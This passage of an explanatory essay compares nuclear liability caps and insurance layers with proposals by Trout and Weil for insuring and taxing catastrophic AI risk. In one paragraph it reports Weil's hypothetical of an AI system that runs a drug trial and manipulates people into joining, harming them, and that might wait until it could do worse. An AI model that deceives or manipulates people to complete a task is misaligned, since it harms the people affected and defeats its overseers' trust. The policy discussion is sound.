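Other countries have similar layers with much lower amounts. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists three layers under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

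### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson call the cap an unjustified subsidy, because nuclear plants don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents they could cause. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, which would leave victims or taxpayers to pay more than $42 billion.

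Supporters reply that an unlimited claim against a bankrupt utility is worth less than a guaranteed claim on a large fund. If a utility has $10 billion in assets, its victims can recover at most that amount plus its insurance. Under the act, they can get up to $16.3 billion, and probably sooner. This is a good argument when the cap is well above what the owner could pay. It is weaker for an owner worth $50 billion, because the cap protects it from paying damages it could afford.

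The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of a severe accident, which nobody knows well. Suppose a reactor might cause a $100 billion accident, leaving $83.7 billion above the cap. If the chance is 1 in a million a year, the cap saves the owner about $84,000 a year. If it is 1 in 10,000, the cap saves about $8.4 million a year, several times the $1.1 million that a single-reactor site pays on average for private insurance.

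Trout and colleagues point out that the government has so far made a modest profit from the scheme. That doesn't settle the question, because a government that covers losses from very rare disasters usually profits until one happens.

### Lower limits for accidents that kill more people

Price-Anderson determines who pays for a nuclear accident, while safety regulators decide what likelihood of an accident is acceptable. British regulators have been unusually explicit about how they decide this. In 1988, after a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, the Health and Safety Executive published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*. It later applied the same approach to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

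The approach sorts risks into three bands. Regulators normally do not tolerate an activity that gives any member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, or any worker more than 1 in 1,000. They regard a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. In the middle band, the operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A shop applies a weaker test to fraud and stops spending on prevention once another dollar would save only a dollar in losses.

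Other limits cover accidents that kill many people at once. The 2001 guide treats a single accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. For nuclear sites, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014) set a level of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 or more, counting later deaths from radiation. Inspectors use these figures as guidance, not as legal limits. The nuclear figure is 20 times lower for twice as many deaths, though part of that difference presumably reflects attitudes to radiation.

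Ten thousand frauds of $100 affect an average fraud rate exactly as much as one fraud of $1 million. Europe's exemption rules come closest to the nuclear approach because they set lower fraud ceilings for larger payments.

The nuclear limits also apply per year, whereas a fraud rate applies per dollar spent. If card spending doubles, fraud can double without changing the rate. Under an annual limit, a developer whose agents perform twice as many tasks has to halve the risk of each task.

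In the first example, ten billion tasks a year gave a 1 in 100 annual chance of disaster. If that disaster killed 100 people, it would be 1,000 times as likely as the British nuclear level allows. To meet that level, the agents could cause such a disaster at most once in a quadrillion tasks. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take three quadrillion tasks without a disaster.

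Nuclear engineers get around this by building the estimate from the failure rates of individual parts. If a pump fails on 1 in 1,000 occasions and its backup fails independently on 1 in 100, both fail on 1 in 100,000. Nobody has a comparable list of parts and failure rates for an AI agent, and two copies of a model are poor backups for each other because they have the same flaws.

Even the nuclear estimates have been far off. Trout reports that a 1975 government-commissioned study put the chance of core damage at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1981, other researchers inferred from premiums that insurers were assuming about 1 in 400. Accident records later showed that the insurers had been closer.

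### Nuclear-style insurance for AI

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls civilian nuclear power the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, but concedes that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear. Proposals based on the nuclear model differ mainly in how they deal with that uncertainty.

The most detailed proposals come from Trout, who now works for an AI insurance company. Trout's 2024 proposal would make developers liable for events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, and only the developer would be liable. The law would also cap the developer's liability and require insurance. Trout doubts that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would make developers any more careful, and expects it would lead them to scale back their activity instead.

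Trout's 2025 article proposes requiring only a few leading developers to carry insurance, with at least about $2 billion of cover, and only for specific catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries, because a subsidiary would have little reason to challenge its parent. Trout would encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, as nuclear operators did. If they didn't form one, the government could force insurance companies to offer the cover jointly.

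Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. American nuclear plants pay about 0.3 percent, or $1.5 million a year for $500 million of cover. A $2 billion policy would pay only 2 percent of a $100 billion disaster. The policy's main purpose would be to give a well-informed insurer a large enough stake to inspect the developer and insist on safeguards.

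Critics doubt that insurers can price such new risks sensibly, but Trout replies that even a rough price is useful, because a premium that rises with the scale of a company's operations discourages it from expanding too fast. Insurers can also refuse to cover a developer that lacks a particular safeguard, even if they can't calculate what that safeguard is worth.

Insurers have done fairly well with dangers they knew about, such as reactor accidents, and very badly with those they hadn't considered. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and afterwards the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Insurers might likewise fail to foresee the AI disaster that actually happens.

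Trout and colleagues suggest copying all three nuclear layers, with private insurers paying first, the AI industry second and the government last. The second layer would fit AI less well, because $15 billion split among 95 reactors is $158 million each, but split among five developers it is $3 billion each. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident." A model's contribution to a cyberattack is harder to identify than a release of radiation.

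For losses that private insurance cannot cover, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that developers pay the government a fee before each large training run. The government used to charge nuclear operators a fee based only on a reactor's maximum power, so running the plant more safely did not lower it. The AI fee would depend on risk, as estimated in a regular survey of experts, including the developers' own. The survey would pay people more when their answer proves more common than the group predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy if most others are honest too. To stop developers from understating risk to lower their own fees, the government could ignore a developer's answers when it sets that developer's fee.

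The survey rewards experts for answering honestly, but their honest answers can still be inaccurate. If no expert has good grounds for choosing between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, the fee could be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Weil prefers to make developers pay for that risk after a smaller accident, because a lawsuit over that accident may be the only chance to charge them for it.

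In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil describes an AI system that runs a drug trial, has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly, and manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages for the wider danger, because a system willing to deceive people might have waited until it could do something much worse.

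Suppose a disaster would cost H and a developer can expect n near misses for every disaster. If courts charge H/n after each near miss, the developer pays H on average for each disaster. This works only if the developer can afford each payment. If each payment can be at most $20 billion, the method can cover disasters of up to $20 trillion when there are 1,000 near misses per disaster, but only up to $200 billion when there are ten.

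The July break-in at Hugging Face looks like the kind of case Weil has in mind. If a court decided that the break-in had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, the extra damages would be $100 million, but at 1 in 100,000 they would be $1 million. It is hard to see what evidence would let a jury choose between the two probabilities.

Trout makes a similar objection, and expects developers to find good lawyers a safer investment than good safeguards. American courts might also rule that punitive damages for harm that never happened violate due process. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges that developers could learn to eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a disaster much less likely. Weil's answer is to set higher damages for accidents whose prevention would do more to reduce the risk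 of disaster, which would require courts to make another difficult estimate.

Weil also rejects a Price-Anderson cap for AI. He argues that nuclear liability can focus on compensating victims because regulators know how to make a reactor safe. Nobody knows which rules would make a very powerful AI system safe, so AI liability has to do more to prevent harm. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disagrees with other legal scholars who see lawsuits as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. He accepts, however, that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as they do with drugs.

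### Deliberate misuse and harm beyond repair

None of these payments would deter someone who wants to cause a disaster. A terrorist who uses an AI model to design a weapon doesn't buy liability insurance or worry about paying damages. Trout accepts that "insurers will never replace the police" and that insurance can reduce only accidents.

Liability could still give the developer a reason to make its model harder to misuse, particularly under Weil's rule, where following standard practice would be no defense. A fund could also help the victims of a deliberate attack. Price-Anderson covers nuclear incidents caused by theft or sabotage, so people near a plant don't have to prove that the release was an accident.

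Weil notes that no one could sue over human extinction, and Trout adds that governments, like companies, would be unable to pay. For losses on that scale, the proposed government fee would work only as a tax on risk. It would give developers a reason to reduce the danger and could fund safety research, but it would not compensate victims.
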